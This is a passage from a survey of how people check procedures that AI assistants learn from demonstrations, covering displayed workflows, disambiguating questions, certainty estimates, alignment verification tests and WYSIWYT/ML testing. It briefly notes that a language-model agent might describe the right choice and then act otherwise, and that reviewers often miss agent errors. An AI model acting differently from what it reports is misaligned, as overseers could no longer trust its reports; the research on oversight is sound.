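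Participants used the display more than the editing functions. Alexandrova and colleagues infer that seeing how the robot represented an action helped people demonstrate it correctly in the first place. A count of the errors people fixed on screen would not include this benefit.

### What a reader can and cannot notice

The wrong arrow in the robot study was visible, but other faults are omissions, which leave nothing for a reader to see. Suppose the ticket procedure is to ask the price, order if it is below $50, collect a confirmation number and authorise payment. If the confirmation number step were missing, many readers would notice, because they know that orders come with numbers. But nothing in the list would make them think of a service charge. Hall's fragments are better at exposing this gap, because they show that the assistant would accept any total. The list also omits situations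 that nobody foresaw, such as an agency starting to ask callers for a membership number.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested how well people find errors with and without a displayed procedure. Their software, Trace2Flow, turns the record of an AI agent's run into a graph of steps that users can inspect, edit and rerun. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that contained an error and judged whether the agent had completed its task. When they had only the chat, a progress list and the output, they judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). With the graph as well, they did so in 15 of 23 (65%). The benefit depended on the error:

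| Error in the run | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The branch that should store non-fiction books was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

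The graph helped most when the error changed its structure. Participants could notice the missing branch because they knew the books should go to three sheets and the graph showed only two. The unused reviews were harder to spot because the graph included the step that read them and lacked only its connection to the next step. The graph for the fictional place looked much like one for a real place.

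Participants who compared the graph with the output and other evidence, such as the original request, judged correctly in 11 of 13 sessions. In the two sessions where participants looked only at the graph, they judged wrongly. These numbers are small, and people who compare sources may be more careful in other ways. Every run contained an error, so the study cannot show how often a graph would lead people to reject a correct run. The participants were also reviewing an agent's work. People who read a procedure learned from their own demonstration know the task better, but they may read into it what they meant to teach.

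Teachers overlook their own errors even while teaching. In *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023), 12 people typed instructions to teach an assistant to make onion soup in a cooking game. If VAL hasn't learned how to "get an onion", it asks how, and keeps asking until every instruction is broken down into moving somewhere or pressing the space bar. A language model interprets the instructions, and users confirm or correct its interpretations. Users approved how it split instructions into steps 93% of the time, which objects it chose 88% of the time, and which details it decided should vary between runs 81% of the time. Nine of the 12 taught the whole recipe, and 10 used the undo button.

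Lawley and MacLellan used these answers as the standard of correctness, so the approval rates cannot measure how often users approved a mistake. In *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks*, Zhou and MacLellan (2024) examined the logs of the same study and found that users often didn't notice their mistakes immediately and carried on teaching. To fix an early mistake, they had to undo the correct instructions that followed it. Participants went through an average of 45 confirmations for one soup, and some found them tedious.

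During the study, a panel listed the actions VAL had learned, such as "get", with a placeholder for the object. Zhou and MacLellan proposed displaying the task as a tree of steps that users can rearrange, but had not yet tested it. The tree might make a misplaced step easier to find, but it would not have revealed a missing condition, because this version of VAL did not learn conditions. All 12 participants had a lot of programming experience, so other users might overlook more.

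### Products that learn from recordings

Commercial agents now learn from recorded demonstrations too. OpenAI added the feature to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026). OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation explains that the user performs a task on a Mac, such as filing an expense, and Codex drafts a skill from the recording. The skill covers when to use it, the inputs it needs, the steps to follow and how to verify the result. The user can ask Codex to refine the draft.

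OpenAI advises users to add important hidden preferences, such as naming conventions and decision points. This is sensible because a recording may not show them, but users still have to think of the missing conditions themselves. Like other plain-language skills, the draft also leaves room for interpretation. Codex uses it as context for the task and may complete the steps with different tools.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a simpler process for its browser extension. The user records the steps and saves the workflow as a shortcut. Users can edit shortcuts in the settings and schedule them to run automatically, but the instructions include no review between recording and saving. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a research system for automating desktop applications, requires such a review, in which a person or another agent inspects the recorded steps and screenshots, refines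 the descriptions and confirms which text inputs may safely change in later runs.

Neither company's documentation reports a test of how well users find errors in what the product has learned. Trace2Flow is the closest substitute, and its 65% figure came from people the researchers explicitly asked to judge the run.

### What reading covers, and whether people look

The reader judges whether the procedure is correct, and can examine the steps, their order and their parameters together. However, a procedure that reads well may still refer to the wrong data. Each Army unit's CPOF repository had its own table of significant events, and a procedure taught in one unit used that unit's table by default. When another unit wanted the procedure, experts had to redirect these references by hand, which required knowing what the procedure's author intended and how the new unit organised its data.

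Reading one procedure also doesn't show how it will interact with others. In CPOF, rules could start a procedure at a set time, when data changed, or when something changed in part of a map. Hundreds of procedures could run at once, and Myers and colleagues found that most users were not equipped to build such combinations.

A display helps only if people look at it. *ALLOY* (2025) describes a system that shows an editable workflow in a side panel and updates it while the user demonstrates a task. Most of the 12 participants in its study said they wanted control over how the system generated the workflow during the demonstration. But when researchers asked afterwards, only 2 had noticed the workflow changing.

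## Asking the user about cases where possible rules disagree

Someone who reads a learned procedure has to work out alone where it might go wrong. Software that learns from examples can help, because it usually finds many rules that fit the user's examples. If two of these rules give different results for a new case, at least one is wrong, and the user can often tell which. The software can look for such cases and ask the user about them.

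### Narrowing down the possible rules

The set of all rules that fit the examples so far is called a version space, an idea from Tom Mitchell. Suppose a user has a list of names and wants only the surnames. The user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". Several rules fit this example, including "take the second word", "take the last word" and "take the last eight characters". The user then types "Turing" next to "Alan Turing", which rules out the eight-character rule because it would give "n Turing". The other two rules fit both examples, so they remain in the set.

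The two rules also agree on "Grace Hopper", so asking the user about that name would waste time. But for "Donald Ervin Knuth", one rule gives "Ervin" and the other gives "Knuth". If the software asks which is right and the user picks "Knuth", only "take the last word" remains.

When many rules remain, the best question splits them most evenly. Suppose eight equally likely rules are left and a question has two possible answers. If four rules give each answer, four will remain whatever the user says. If seven give one answer and one gives the other, the expected number left is (7 × 7 + 1 × 1)/8 = 6.25. With even splits, three questions are enough to find one rule among eight, and log₂ n questions are enough for n rules.

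Finding such a question can take a lot of computation. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) show that choosing the most pertinent question is hard in general. They use a greedy method, which picks the question that looks most informative now without planning later ones.

### Browsing programs or answering questions

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tested questions of this kind on people extracting data from text files. Their software, FlashProg, learns programs from passages the user highlights, such as author names in a bibliography. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit a few examples. FlashProg can store this many because the programs share parts. If 1,000 rules for where a passage starts and 1,000 rules for where it ends fit the examples, any start rule can be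 combined with any end rule, so 2,000 stored rules represent a million programs.

FlashProg ranks the programs and applies the top one. Users can correct it by browsing an English paraphrase of the program and replacing any part with one of five alternatives, or by answering questions. To find a question, FlashProg makes variants of the top program by swapping in up to ten alternatives for a part, and runs them on the user's file. At the first place where a variant gives a different result, it asks the user which of two passages to highlight, if either. The answer becomes a new example, and FlashProg learns again.

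Every answer makes the set of possible programs smaller, although this method doesn't look for the question that would split the set most evenly. Picking out one program among 10³⁰ would take about 100 yes-or-no questions, even if each one split the set in half. In the user study, though, no field needed more than five rounds, presumably because many of the programs gave the same results on the file.

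The 29 people who completed the study extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results for chairs, and a log of biology experiments. Each person used a different version of FlashProg for each file: one with only highlighting, one that added browsing, and one that added questions. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 6 to 13 places in each file, which they had chosen in advance as needing attention.

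People made fewer errors with questions than with highlighting only (p = 0.01). Browsing also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06), and the difference between browsing and questions was not significant. Neither feature significantly affected how long people took.

The two features differed more in how many people used them. Although FlashProg opened the relevant panel automatically, only 13 participants (45%) used the browser, while 27 (93%) used the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 and of browsing at 4.2. Mayer and colleagues suspect that browsing reduced errors partly because people spent longer looking at the screen. Questions seem to be a good way to present information that people overlook in a display, since users are prompted to respond.

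Participants were somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07), but they did not trust the program significantly more to handle other files. This caution was reasonable, because FlashProg takes its questions from the file at hand. Mayer and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method by Susmit Jha and colleagues, which invents an input for which two programs give different outputs. An invented input can cover cases that the file lacks, though the user may find it harder to judge. More than 50 other people quit the study before the end, so the opinions come from the more persistent users.

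### Questions about a sequence of events

For a procedure that reacts to events, the user may need to judge a whole sequence. *Generating Annotated Behavior Models from End-User Scenarios*, by Damas, Lambeau and colleagues, describes a method in which users provide a few scenarios of what a system should do and, optionally, what it must not do. The main example is a train controller that starts and stops the train, opens and closes the doors, and responds to a passenger alarm.

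The software first builds a state machine that allows only the scenarios the user supplied. It then generalises by merging states. For example, if it treats the state after "start, stop" as the same as the initial state, the train can start and stop any number of times. Before accepting a merge, the software generates scenarios that the merged machine would allow but the current one would not, and asks the user to accept or reject each one. If the user accepts them all, the merge becomes permanent. If the user rejects one, the software cancels the merge and keeps that scenario as an example of what must not happen.

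One question is whether the controller may start the train again after starting and stopping it, and the user should accept this. Another is whether the controller may open and then close the doors after the train has started and a passenger has pressed the alarm. The user should reject this, because the train is still moving.

The basic method asks 20 questions about the train, and the user should reject 17 of them. Some are odd, such as one where the alarm signal reaches the controller although nobody has pressed the alarm. An improved version first tries the merges that the existing scenarios support best, and learns the same machine with 3 questions. A second example, a pump that drains a mine but must stay off when there is too much methane, also takes 3 questions. The software already had a model of the methane sensor, which saved the user 2 more questions.

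These examples show that a few good questions can replace many poor ones. Damas and colleagues specify the correct answer to each question themselves, so the examples don't measure how often users would answer correctly. The method also can't ask about events that never occur in a scenario. When the software learned an alarm clock from one scenario, it asked one question and produced an incomplete machine. Someone had to supply another scenario to complete it.

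### Estimating when to stop teaching

A teacher also has to decide when an assistant has had enough examples. Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2026) designed *STAND*, a learner that reports its certainty about each case. STAND learns preconditions, the conditions under which a single step applies. In the definition by Jiang and colleagues, the condition C specifies when a whole procedure applies.

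STAND works with VAL, the assistant that learned to make onion soup, and with AI2T, which lets people build tutoring programs by demonstrating solutions and grading the agent's attempts. Both systems learn what to do from a few examples but often need dozens to learn when to do it. The agent proposes an action, the teacher marks it correct or incorrect, and STAND adjusts the preconditions.

An ordinary decision tree can learn from the same marks. At each branch, it uses the test that best separates correct from incorrect examples, such as "is the price below $50?" With few examples, several tests may work about equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. STAND keeps every test that scores within 10% of the best, and narrows this margin as examples accumulate. Tests that select the same examples share a single branch, which keeps the structure small. The result is an approximate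 version space of all the trees that fit about as well as the best one.

At each endpoint of the tree, STAND also lists every feature value shared by the examples there. Suppose all the ticket orders a teacher approved were for orchestra seats below $50 and took place on a weekday. "Weekday" is then on the list, even if no test in the tree uses it. It may be part of the true condition or a coincidence, so STAND should assign less certainty to an order on a Sunday.

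STAND calculates its certainty that a case has a certain label, such as "correct", by multiplying two numbers:

certainty = overlap × agreement

The overlap is the share of the listed features that the case has, averaged over all the endpoints it reaches. An endpoint with a different label counts as zero. The agreement is the share of alternative tests that the case passes, among those leading to the branches and endpoints on its route. Both are averages that give less weight to branches with few examples.

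Suppose a case reaches two endpoints labelled "correct", and has 9 of 10 listed features at one and 7 of 10 at the other. With equal weights, the overlap is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. If the case passes 3 of 4 alternative tests, the agreement is 0.75 and the certainty is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the second endpoint were labelled "incorrect" instead, the certainty would be 0.9/2 × 0.75 ≈ 0.34 for "correct" and 0.7/2 × 0.75 ≈ 0.26 for "incorrect". Weitekamp and colleagues deliberately don't make the two add up to 1, because then doubt about one label would count as evidence for the other, and an unfamiliar case could get a high score.

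They tested STAND on a strategy game called Dice Adventure, on two kinds of arithmetic tutoring, and on artificial data. The artificial data had 400 features, most of them irrelevant, and only 20 of the 100 training examples were negative. The table gives the accuracy on held-out cases for the version of STAND that does best on the artificial data. This version adjusts estimates from small groups of examples towards those from larger groups.

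| Task | Training examples | STAND | Ordinary decision tree | Runs in which STAND made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice Adventure | 25 | 99.51% | not stated | 39 of 40 |
| Fractions | 25 | 99.88% | 98.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Multi-column addition | 25 | 99.43% | 95.4% | 16 of 40 |
| Artificial data | 100 | 92.8% | 88.6% | not stated |

XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, reached 84.8% on the artificial data, and a neural network reached 56.7%. STAND also repeated old mistakes less often after learning from a new example. Wrongly permitted actions recurred in 2.2% of cases per update, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary tree. This matters because a teacher who has corrected a mistake is unlikely to check it again.

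The most useful result for deciding when to stop comes from the artificial data. When STAND's certainty that an action was correct was about 100%, the action was correct 99.71% of the time, or roughly one error in 345 actions. If a task had 30 such steps and their errors were independent, about 92% of runs (0.9971³⁰) would contain no wrong action.

Changes in STAND's certainty score are a weaker guide. After about ten examples, 60% to 70% of these changes were in the right direction, compared with little more than 50% for other methods. A teacher should therefore pay more attention to whether certainty has reached 100% than to whether it rose after the last example. Low scores also identify cases to teach next. When each new example was the case a method was least certain about, STAND benefited most over the first 20 examples.

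The 99.71% covers only actions that STAND predicts are correct, not actions that the agent should have taken but didn't. Weitekamp and colleagues consider these omissions easy to fix, because the agent gets stuck and the teacher can demonstrate the next step. That is true during teaching, but an assistant that gets stuck when nobody is there may leave the task half done.

*STAND* claims in its lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, that the method can help users know when they have finished training. The experiments support this only indirectly, because a program marked the actions instead of a human teacher. In Dice Adventure, the program used the complete rules that STAND was meant to learn, whereas real teachers make mistakes. On six standard datasets, most of them noisy, this version of STAND averaged 86.4%, close to the ordinary tree's 85.8% and a little below XGBoost's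 88.6%. This suggests that errors in the data don't severely harm its performance, but a teacher's errors may be less random than the noise in these datasets.

### A driving test for the learner

A person can also question the learner, to test it after it has finished learning. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test in *Value Alignment Verification*. They want a short test that any robot with the right goal would pass and any other would fail.

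They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a score. In their main theorem, the score is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The human's weights are w and the robot's are w′. The theorem assumes that both use the same features and that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses the best actions for its own goal. The robot counts as aligned if every behavior that is optimal under its goal is also optimal under the human's.

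To build the test, the software compares a best action with a worse one in each state, according to the human's goal. For each action, it calculates how much of each feature the robot can expect to collect if it takes that action and then behaves as the human would want, with less weight on later steps. Δ is the best action's totals minus the worse action's, and the robot passes the comparison when w′ · Δ > 0. A robot that passes all the comparisons is aligned. Many comparisons are redundant, so the software removes them.

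In one example, a robot is on an island, and the human's goal gives 50 points for a green target square, −1 for a white square and −50 for a blue water square. The tester only needs to ask whether the robot prefers going to the target over crossing more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares over water. The robot's own numbers may differ from the human's as long as they lead to the same choices, so the tester doesn't have to find out its exact goal.

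People usually can't write down their goals as weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's preferences between pairs of routes. In a driving simulation, they first used a program with a known goal in place of the human. The best tests identified aligned and misaligned goals with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only 6 of the program's 100 preferences. In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is too low for a test meant to decide whether someone can rely on the robot.

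A few answers can stand for behaviour everywhere else only because the robot is assumed to be rational. Brown and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot that acts partly at random may happen to choose well each time. If a robot takes a right action in some state 99% of the time, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of passing 100 checks of that state. Asking for preferences avoids this problem only if the robot acts on the preferences it reports. An AI agent based on a language model might describe the right choice and then do something else.

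### Mistakes that no question reveals

The standard of correctness is always a person's judgement of particular cases. Judging cases is easier than writing a specification, and the user doesn't have to find the important ones. The check covers differences between possible rules or goals in the situations that the software can find or construct.

The right rule may not be among those the software considers. After the user picks "Knuth", only "take the last word" remains, so the software has nothing left to ask. It will then shorten "John von Neumann" to "Neumann", although the user wants "von Neumann". Adding the rule "take everything after the first space" would not help, because it gives "Ervin Knuth" where the user picked "Knuth". If the software can't express that "von" belongs to a surname, it can narrow the set to one rule that is still wrong. FlashProg has a limit of this kind, because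 its language for extracting text can't express every combination of conditions with "and" and "or".

Missing features are a problem for STAND's certainty, as they are for the calendar manager's confidence score. If the date is not one of the features, a driving test would pass a ticket assistant that buys seats for the wrong night. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can sometimes detect that their features don't explain what a person wants, and ask about the missing one. But a robot can detect this only if the person does something the existing features don't explain, and ten ordinary ticket purchases may not include such a case.

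This method also misses mistakes that all the candidates share. Suppose the ticket assistant is deciding between "take the grand tier when it has room" and "take whatever the agency offers first". It would ask about a call in which the agency offers the orchestra first. But if both candidates authorise payment without checking the total, both would pay a $4,000 service charge, so the assistant wouldn't ask about it. Hall's review would show the user this fault, because it covers what the procedure does even where the candidates agree.

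Users can also answer wrongly. A user who picks "Ervin" by accident removes the right rule. If later answers contradict this one, the software may find that no rule fits and report a problem. Otherwise, the wrong rule remains. Damas and colleagues describe their method as highly sensitive to such errors, and it never undoes a merge that the user has approved.

They also found that larger systems, such as web applications, can produce too many questions for users to answer. Extra information from an analyst reduces the number, but then an end user can no longer use the method alone. If a user has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 3 improved train questions right is about 86%. For the original 20, it is about 36%. Asking fewer questions therefore reduces errors as well as effort, but it also leaves fewer answers that could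 help reveal a mistake.

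## Letting users test a trained assistant: the WYSIWYT/ML studies

A question that separates two candidate rules helps software learn, but users may also want to test an assistant that has already learned its task, to find out where they can rely on it. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) compares this kind of testing with active learning for classifiers, which are programs that give each input one label from a fixed list, such as the right folder for an email. In active learning, the program picks the examples it would learn most from. This produces a better program, while testing gives the user a better idea of where the program fails.

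### From spreadsheet cells to sorted messages

The method began with spreadsheets, which many people write but few test. In *A Methodology to Improve Dependability in Spreadsheets*, Burnett, Fisher and Rothermel describe a system called "What You See Is What You Test", or WYSIWYT. When users tick a cell whose value looks right, the display shows that cell, and the cells that feed into it, as better tested. If they mark a value as wrong, the software estimates which contributing cells are likely at fault. It can also generate new inputs for untested parts of the spreadsheet.

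In *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to an assistant that sorts messages by topic and called the result WYSIWYT/ML, for machine learning. Each message and its predicted topic form a test case, which the user tests by judging the topic right or wrong. The system recommends which predictions to check, extends each verdict to similar messages, and shows how much of the assistant's work these verdicts cover. It updates this figure as the assistant learns and new messages arrive.

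The assistant's developers can't do this testing in advance, because the assistant keeps learning from its user after they deliver it. They also don't know how that user wants messages sorted.

### Three rules for choosing what to check

If an assistant is right 85% of the time, a user who checks messages at random will find about one mistake for every seven messages checked. Kulesza and colleagues tried three rules for finding mistakes with fewer checks, which Groce and colleagues later defined formally.

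The first rule picks the messages about which the classifier is least confident. For a message i, the classifier estimates the probability of each label ℓ and predicts the most probable one. The rule sorts messages by that highest probability, starting with the lowest:

p(i) = max over ℓ of P(ℓ | i)

The second rule picks messages that are unlike the ones the assistant learned from. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the words in two messages. If a and b are lists of word counts, then

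sim(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 0 if the messages share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The distance d is usually defined as 1 − sim. The rule averages the distance from message i to every message t in the training set T, and starts with the highest average:

D(i) = (1/|T|) × Σ d(i, t)

The third rule picks messages with few informative words. A word w is informative if knowing whether a message contains it greatly reduces the uncertainty H about the label L, a quantity known as information gain:

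IG(w) = H(L) − H(L | w)

The software puts the 20 words with the highest information gain into a set K. It scores each message i by counting how many of those words the message contains, r(i) = |W(i) ∩ K|, where W(i) is the set of words in the message. The rule starts with the lowest-scoring messages.

### How one verdict spreads

When the user judges a message, WYSIWYT/ML applies the same verdict to every untested message that has the same predicted topic and a similarity above 0.05. It shows these inferred verdicts in grey so the user can tell them apart and change them.

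Suppose five messages each contain four different words after the software drops common ones such as "the". The similarity of two messages is then the number of words they share divided by four. The user approves the first message.

| Message | Words | Predicted topic | Similarity to message 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honda, tyres, winter, grip | Cars | – | Approved by the user |
| 2 | tyres, snow, grip, price | Cars | 2/4 = 0.5 | Approved by the software |
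| 3 | honda, helmet, gloves, ride | Cars | 1/4 = 0.25 | Approved by the software |
| 4 | tyres, chain, ride, helmet | Motorcycles | 1/4 = 0.25 | None, because the topic differs |
| 5 | choir, hymn, parish, organ | Cars | 0 | None |

One click has produced verdicts on three of the five messages, so coverage is 60%. Message 5 is clearly in the wrong place, but the display shows it as untested. Message 3 is a bigger problem. It is about motorcycling, but the software has approved it because Honda makes both cars and motorcycles. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.05 in pilot tests, and it is low enough to make such mistakes likely. Two messages of 19 different words each would exceed it by sharing a single word (1/19 ≈ 0.053).

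Hall's trust library also extends a user's approval to other cases, but users see the condition that defines a class of situations before they accept it. In WYSIWYT/ML, the user sees one message, and the software decides which others resemble it.

Requiring the same topic is useful when the assistant changes. If the assistant later moves message 2 to Motorcycles, the inferred approval lapses and coverage falls to 40%. New messages unlike any the user has tested also lower coverage. A drop in coverage is the user's cue to test again. The 2011 study examined only a user's first assessment of an assistant, so it provides no evidence that people notice this cue or act on it.

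### What users found in ten minutes

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 48 people at a university, none of them computer science majors. The messages came from four internet newsgroups, on cars, motorcycles, computers and religion, and the researchers treated the newsgroup where a message was posted as its correct topic. They trained the assistant on 120 messages and gave participants sets of 200 others. The assistant had sorted 85% of each set correctly, which left about 30 mistakes.

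Every participant worked under four conditions, with a different set of messages and ten minutes for each. Three conditions each used WYSIWYT/ML with one of the rules. In the fourth, participants could mark and sort messages in the same way but received no recommendations or inferred verdicts.

| Average per participant | Low confidence | Unlike training messages | Few informative words | No assistance |
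|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found, out of 30 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Own sense of success, out of 21 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

All three rules clearly outperformed unassisted testing (p < 0.001), but users of the best one still missed about 18 of the 30 mistakes. People also judged their own performance poorly. Without assistance, they found about half as many mistakes as with the confidence rule but felt only slightly less successful. Because the unassisted condition lacked both recommendations and inferred verdicts, the study can't show how much each contributed.

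With WYSIWYT/ML, participants made an average of 55 test actions, which led to verdicts on 117 of the 200 messages. Two participants covered all 200. The researchers later applied participants' tests to a set of 1,448 messages without involving users. The software inferred 568 further verdicts on average, for a total of 623, or 43% of the set.

These totals are impressive only if the inferred verdicts are right. The inferred approvals matched the true topic 92% of the time, the same rate as the participants' own approvals, and Kulesza and colleagues conclude that users could safely skip those messages when looking for mistakes. But the assistant had already classified 85% of the messages correctly, so approving every message would have scored 85%. With about 55 inferred approvals per session, an 8% error rate means that roughly four mistakes got a grey tick, and users who skip the messages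 with grey ticks would miss them.

Inferred rejections did much worse and were correct only 19% of the time. Rejecting messages at random would have been correct about 15% of the time, so these verdicts carried almost no information. They did little harm, because there were only about seven per session and each merely prompted the user to look at a message. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a different similarity threshold for rejections. For the larger set, they report only the number of verdicts (623), not their accuracy.

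### Mistakes made with confidence

Groce and colleagues compared the rules on a much larger scale by using known correct labels in place of a user's judgments. They tested two common types of classifier, naive Bayes and support vector machines, on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and emails from one Enron employee. For each of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, they trained classifiers on 100 to 2,000 examples and used each rule to pick between 5 and 25 items to test. They scored each rule by the share of its picks that the classifier had mislabeled.

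The confidence rule did best in five of the six combinations, and all three rules beat random choice in all six. In the most striking case, the classifier mislabelled 3.5% of Reuters stories, but 63% of the items the confidence rule picked were mistakes, about 18 times the rate for random picks.

Groce and colleagues also simulated strategies people might use without help, such as checking a typical example of each topic or messages full of informative words. These were usually no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get typical cases right. Someone who tries a new assistant on a few obvious examples will therefore learn little about where it fails.

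The picks might have been many instances of the same fault, so the researchers removed items that closely resembled one already picked. The two best rules still did well. The researchers also retrained classifiers after correcting some mistakes. Items similar to a corrected one were about twice as likely as random items to change from a wrong label to the right one. This gives some support to treating similar mistakes as one fault, though it doesn't show that a correct label on one message is good evidence about another.

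As the classifier's confidence rose, the confidence rule stopped finding mistakes. Groce and colleagues call confident mistakes surprise failures. They matter a great deal for assistants that act without asking when they are confident, as the calendar manager of Kozierok and Maes did. The rule that looks for unfamiliar items found significantly more surprise failures than random choice in three of the six combinations, at every confidence level the researchers examined from 0.5 to 0.9. It did poorly in one combination, possibly because most mistakes there involved newsgroups with overlapping subjects.

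One message in the 2011 study was an example of this. It asked, in two short sentences, whether anyone knew about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the assistant confidently filed it under computers instead of religion. Among participants whose set included the message, 19 of 23 found the mistake when using the rule for few informative words, compared with 9 of 24 when using the confidence rule. Kulesza and colleagues wanted to combine the rules, which seems sensible because they fail in different ways, but did not test a combination.

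Rules that select likely mistakes for testing make an assistant look less accurate than it is. A user who checked 20 of the Reuters stories chosen for low confidence would see about 13 errors and might abandon a classifier that is right 96.5% of the time. To estimate how often an assistant fails, the user also needs to check a random sample.

### When the tester is wrong

A follow-up study later in 2011, *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants* by Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues, examined whether other people's tests could help catch the mistakes a lone tester misses. In it, 48 students tested the same kind of assistant with the confidence rule. Working alone, they missed about 16 mistakes in each set of roughly 200 messages. When they could also see the verdicts of 11 earlier testers, only about 4 remained unfound.

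Groups also gave more false approvals, with six testers marking an average of 8.2 of the assistant's mistakes as correct, compared with 3.1 for a single tester. The average fell to 6.9 with 11 testers, because more people could outvote someone who had misjudged a message. In the largest group, 87% of participants' own tests repeated a test someone else had done, so they didn't simply accept the group's work. This cross-checking is a reasonable safeguard for a mail filter shared by an office, but it isn't available for a private assistant, because colleagues don't know where its owner wants things filed.

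Shinsel and colleagues noticed that people who spent more time on high-priority messages found more mistakes but achieved lower coverage. Messages that are hard for the assistant to classify tend to be unlike the rest, so judging one covers few others. Users can raise coverage faster by approving typical messages, but those are the ones the assistant is least likely to get wrong. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a user has found the assistant's mistakes.

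### Assistants that take many steps

Participants in the 2011 study made a test action about every 11 seconds. They were checking how short newsgroup posts had been classified, with only four possible answers. An AI agent that analyses sales figures or books a trip takes many steps, and a user has to understand them before judging the result.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight analyses of marketing data. An AI model had written the code and a plain-language explanation of it, which the researchers corrected where necessary. Participants saw only the explanation. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its method in their own words, and offered the best three a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. Participants found none of the flaws consistently,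 and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays.

A second group of 18 people saw explanations divided into clear steps. This helped with one fairly obvious flaw, where the AI was supposed to find the best price in a range but had tried only one price. Eight of 9 people who saw the steps alone noticed it, compared with 5 of 10 in the first group. When the explanation also listed two alternatives for each step, only 4 of 9 noticed. On half of the tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are too small to show which format is better, but neither made people reliable at finding flaws.

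Studies of agents have tested displays more than ways of choosing what to check, so they don't directly repeat the WYSIWYT/ML experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions.

Summaries that grouped several steps were easier to read but could hide the errors. A new interface made people more confident in their judgments, especially when they were wrong.

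*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result from a test in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. Accuracy rose from 80% with the ordinary display to 93% with the new one (p = 0.031). But a person can know which files an agent produced without knowing whether their contents are correct. Such checks are also slow. The new display saved 59 seconds per question about the agent's use of time, so those answers must have averaged more than a minute with the ordinary display.

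Choosing what to show users may help more than improving their judgement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. This suggests that recommendations like those in WYSIWYT/ML could still direct users to the right part of an agent's work, though users may misjudge what they see there.

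Spreading a user's verdict on one call to similar calls would be harder to carry over to the ticket assistant. Two calls may differ only in the day, Friday or Saturday, or in the price, $95 or $950. Both have the same outcome, an order, and a measure of shared words would rate them as very similar. The user's approval of the first would therefore spread to the second, even though the day or the price is what the user cares about.

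### What a user's verdicts cover

The user judges whether outputs are correct, and the software applies those judgements to cases the user hasn't seen. The check covers individual outputs for inputs that have already arrived. Unlike the spreadsheet system, WYSIWYT/ML doesn't generate new inputs, so a kind of message the user has never received stays untested until one arrives. The rules also treat all mistakes as equally serious, so a court summons in the junk folder gets no higher priority than a misfiled newsletter.

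The main practical concern is that people may not do this testing. Participants in the 2011 study tested because the researchers asked them to. Kulesza and colleagues expect the method to suit people whose work depends on the assistant. Groce and colleagues cite research on spreadsheets suggesting that users may be willing to judge fewer than ten outputs, far fewer than the 55 test actions used to calculate the study's coverage figures.

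## Proving that a procedure meets a written specification

People who test an assistant see only a sample of what it can do. If they can write a precise specification of what they want, software can sometimes prove that a procedure meets it in every situation the software can represent, including ones nobody has tried.

### Plans that are correct by construction

A planner provides this guarantee as it creates the procedure. It starts with a description of the current state, a goal, and a model that lists the preconditions and effects of each available action. Ordering two seats, for example, might have the precondition that the agency has two seats left and the effect that the user has two tickets. A plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold when that action begins and the goal holds after the last action.

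However, both the model and the goal may be wrong. Classical planning assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely and that only the agent changes it. At a ticket agency, other customers may buy the last two seats while the assistant is asking for the price, so a plan that is correct in the model can still leave the user without tickets.

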